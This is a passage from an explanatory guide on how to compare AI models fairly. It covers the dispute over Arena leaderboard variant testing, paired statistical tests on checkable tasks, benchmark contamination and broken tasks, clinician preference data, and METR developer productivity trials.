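Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

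LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, and it supports the argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a company can turn such noise into an advantage if it may publish only the higher score.

The two sides also disagreed about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several variants, but their paper gives conflicting figures, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives 14 points for 50 identical models, so LMArena's figure is plausible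 as an estimate of luck alone.

New votes remove the effect of luck on a model's score, which is Arena's main defence. Arena also argues that any larger gain must be real, since a leaderboard should help companies find their best model. But a company that tests many variants on Arena finds the one that Arena's visitors like best, which may not be the most accurate or the best at code. New votes from the same kind of visitor will confirm that choice. Singh and colleagues note that companies usually finish development with several candidates good at different things, so a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release.

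Companies can also train their models on the questions visitors ask. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't reliably predict human votes on the live site. The exact gain may well not carry over, but practising on visitors' questions probably helps at least a little.

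LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this point. The researchers found no private models from academic labs during the months they studied.

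### The rules since then

Some of the rules have changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current ones, which can be compared with what Singh and colleagues asked for:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Companies see private results first and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed limit |
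| Show models to voters in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, and the calculation gives more weight to rarely seen pairings |
| Retire closed and open models in equal shares | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both weaker and dearer than several others |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Two further rules address the problems of 2025 more directly. If a company wants a score listed before a model's official release, it has to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the tested one. If the public model differs, Arena removes the model. Under these rules, Arena would have removed the experimental Maverick if someone had noticed the difference.

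The other rule concerns lucky scores. Since September 2025, a model that companies first tested in private is labeled "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes after release. These votes reduce the effect of the luck that helped the chosen variant, but they can't correct for a variant that suits Arena's visitors unusually well. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the companies concerned, whereas Scale AI has promised not to give outsiders the votes behind Showdown.

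The same precaution is useful in an office test. Someone who picks the best of ten system prompts should run it again on new requests before quoting its win rate.

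## Test on tasks whose results can be checked

Even a fair vote with thousands of voters shows only which answers people prefer. Checkable tasks show whether those answers are also correct.

Some reviews report both impressions and checkable results. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, called Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "a model we actually enjoy talking to" after about a week of use. They also found that it wrote 1,288 words when asked for 1,000, and that five of 27 quotations were not in the source. Because a model can be pleasant to work with and still invent quotations, someone who needs quotations should care more about the count of invented quotations. A short script could repeat that count for any rival model.

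### Setting up the test

The evaluator should choose the tasks and agree on the rule for reaching a verdict before seeing how either model does. Good tasks can come from work the team has already finished, such as a bug with a known fix or a set of accounts with a known error.

Another advantage of private work is that the models have probably not seen the solutions in training, whereas they may have seen the solutions to public tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI warns of possible contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the tasks during training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concludes that contamination and design faults have left the benchmark with no meaningful signal about software skills. A model that remembers a fix gets the same score as one that works it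 out, so contamination can change which model wins if only one of them has seen the fixes.

Both models should attempt the same tasks, preferably several times each, because results vary from run to run. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an extreme case, with 153 runs by 18 models, an average of 8.5 each, on the single task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Some runs lasted eight days. Repeating one task can show which model is better at it, but not whether that model would also be better at another. An evaluator with plenty of suitable tasks should therefore run each one two or three times and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

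The marking rule has to cover refusals as well as wrong answers. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark. If six of those answers were right, the model would have solved 86% of the tasks it attempted but 6% of the whole set. Someone who wants to use the model for this work needs to know the second figure. The first is closer to a measure of the model's skill, but it comes from only seven tasks, which may be easier than the rest.

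Where a program can't mark the results, a person can compare them with the known solution, without knowing which model produced which.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once. A solves 130 and B solves 118.

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 100 | 30 |
| A fails | 18 | 52 |

The models had the same result on 152 tasks, which therefore can't show which model is better. Only the other 48 can. If A and B were equally good, each of these 48 would be as likely to go to A as to B. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, measures how far the split is from even:

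*z* = (30 − 18) / √(30 + 18) = 12 / 6.93 = 1.73

Significance at the usual 5% level requires a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction. A *z* of 1.73 falls short, with a *p*-value of about 0.08, or about 0.11 by an exact coin-toss calculation.

An unpaired test ignores which tasks each model solved. It treats the two scores, 65% and 59%, as if they came from separate sets of 200 tasks:

*z* = (0.65 − 0.59) / √(0.62 × 0.38 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.06 / 0.0485 = 1.24

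Here 0.62 is the average of the two scores. The *p*-value is about 0.22, so the same results look much weaker.

Pairing helps because some tasks are easier than others. With separate sets, one model might get the easier tasks, and the unpaired test has to account for that. Here both models had the same tasks and tended to solve the same ones. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect about 53 tasks solved only by A and 41 only by B. The paired test would then also give a *z* of about 1.2, so pairing would not help.

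Neither test shows conclusively which model is better. A's lead is 6 percentage points with a margin of error of almost 7, so the results are consistent with anything from a lead of less than 1 point for B to a lead of nearly 13 points for A. If the proportions stayed the same, a paired test would need about 510 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and an unpaired test would need about 1,000 per model.

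Many of the 48 split results may also be due to chance. If rerunning a model changes 13% of its results, as in Liu and Han's study, two runs of the same model would split on 26 of the 200 tasks. Running each model several times on every task reduces this noise. The evaluator can then calculate each model's success rate on each task, subtract one model's rate from the other's, and test whether the average of the 200 differences is above zero. With three runs per task, the sample size is still 200, not 600, because runs of the same task are not independent.

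### Doctors' votes and the safety of the answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026), a medical study, argues that even experts don't reliably prefer correct answers, which is a reason to check results rather than rely on votes. It used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers to medical questions without seeing the models' names. More than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models that are now old. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or lower meant a clinically important failure.

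The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety and describes a negative association between the two. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Winning answers were also systematically longer than losing ones. Long answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time and short ones 22.6%, though harder questions may have drawn longer answers.

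The negative association is doubtful. Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 across models between preference and the rate of harmlessness failures, and conclude that preferred models failed more often. That follows if they measured preference as rank, where 1 is best. If they measured it as strength, the correlation would mean the opposite. But the strengths and failure rates they list for twelve of the models have a correlation of only −0.06, and the third most preferred model, DeepSeek-Chat, had the lowest failure rate, at 5.0%.

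The models also answered different questions, so a model's failure rate depends partly on which questions it was given. Models that could read images were tested more often on heart traces, where 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy.

Individual votes are better evidence, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question and the same clinician rated both. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 5,168 such comparisons:

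| | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The paper emphasises that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes and no better on accuracy in 39.0%, but most of these were ties. When clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. So they rarely voted against their own view of what was accurate or safe, but they considered the two answers equally safe in many votes and chose between them on other grounds.

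Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The paper calls the first three "surface" features, but completeness is more than that in medicine, where leaving out a warning can hurt someone.

The ratings also can't reveal errors that the clinicians missed. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose will misjudge the answer in both the vote and the rating. To find out how often clinicians prefer an unsafe answer, a second group would have to check the answers against guidelines without knowing how the first group voted.

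### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge something as easy to measure as their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

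The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They believed they had been faster even though the slowdown was calculated from task times they had reported themselves.

This trial compared using AI with not using it, so it can't show which of two models is better. It does show that people can feel faster with AI when they are actually slower. If two models inflate that feeling equally, a user might still rank them correctly, but the trial didn't test this.

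The 19% slowdown is also out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect.

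METR (2026) believes that the real speed-up was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large it was. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record.

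Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but again rely on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Giving everyone the same task is another way to prevent people from holding tasks back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot that used this design to compare two models directly. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The result comes from a single task, and the gap could be much smaller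 on work that Opus 4.6 already does well.

### What checked tasks miss

A program can check whether a condolence letter has the right name and length, but not whether it is kind. People still need to judge taste and tone in a blinded vote.

Long, open-ended work is also hard to check, and a model that succeeds on shorter tasks may still fail at it. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark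 results. One likely reason is that models are easiest to train on tasks a program can mark, so they may be better at these than at other work.

A test can also cover too narrow a range of work. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified consists mainly of simple bugs in well-known projects, so its scores may be a poor guide for someone who maintains an obscure internal system.

The marking itself can also be wrong. OpenAI checked the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the instructions. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI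 has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

Solutions can also pass sound tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The review also included human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Any team with human graders can copy this control by mixing in solutions it already knows are good.

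Unlike a human developer, the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't mean that half of their work was useless. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, which matters more for comparing models. A comparison based only on passing the tests would have missed this difference and made GPT-5 look relatively better.

Random marking errors can hide a real difference. Suppose 140 of 200 tasks are sound, with 21 solved only by A and 13 only by B, which gives a *z* of 1.37. If the marking of the other 60 is random and each model passes half of them by luck, about 15 more tasks will be marked as solved only by A and about 15 more only by B. The split becomes 36 to 28, and *z* falls to 1.00. Removing the broken tasks therefore makes the test more sensitive even though it leaves fewer tasks. Whoever removes them shouldn't know which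 model benefits.

### How to read votes and task results together

If model A wins the blinded vote and also solves clearly more tasks, the simplest explanation is that A is better at this kind of work. Neither a preference for its style nor a lucky choice of tasks would explain both results. But if the team ran each model in its own product, the results support only the claim that A's product is better. A team that wants to build on the model should repeat the tasks with both models in the same harness. A team that wants the product could try both products on live work for a few weeks, assigning each job to one of them at random and recording the time and corrections it needed.

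A clear vote for A doesn't yet conflict with a narrow, uncertain lead for B on the tasks. The team needs to run more tasks to find out whether the two results really disagree.

When A clearly wins the vote and B clearly solves more tasks, the team should first check whether the two tests used similar requests. A may be better at letters and B at calculations. If the requests were similar, the team should next have judges vote blind on the answers to the checked tasks, without telling them the marks, and look at the tasks that only one model got right. Suppose there are 48. If the judges prefer the correct answer in 40, they can recognise correctness, and A's win must come mainly from tasks that both models solved or both failed. Style is a reasonable way to choose between two correct answers. If they prefer the correct answer in only 25, they are doing little better than guessing, and their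 vote is no evidence of accuracy.

In either case, B is the safer choice where mistakes have serious consequences. The team can also prompt B to give clearer or warmer answers, then repeat the vote. It should repeat the tasks too, because an instruction about style can reduce accuracy.

A's advantage may also disappear when both models run in a shared harness. Most likely, A's own harness produced the advantage, and someone buying the finished product can still reasonably choose A. But the shared harness may instead suit A badly. Running B in A's harness, if possible, helps distinguish these explanations. If B then does as well as A, the harness produced the advantage. If A still does better, it may work especially well with that harness.

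An advantage can also seem to disappear by chance. Suppose A leads by 12 tasks out of 200 when each model has its own harness, and by 4 when they share one. Each lead has a standard error of about 7 tasks. If the errors are independent, the drop of 8 tasks has a standard error of about 10, so the team would need many more tasks to show that the harness made any difference.

If A loses its lead in the vote but the task results stay the same in both set-ups, A's product was probably making its answers more appealing without making them more accurate. The team can test this by adding the text of A's prompt scaffold to B's requests and holding the vote again. If B now wins the votes that A used to win, the prompts were responsible.
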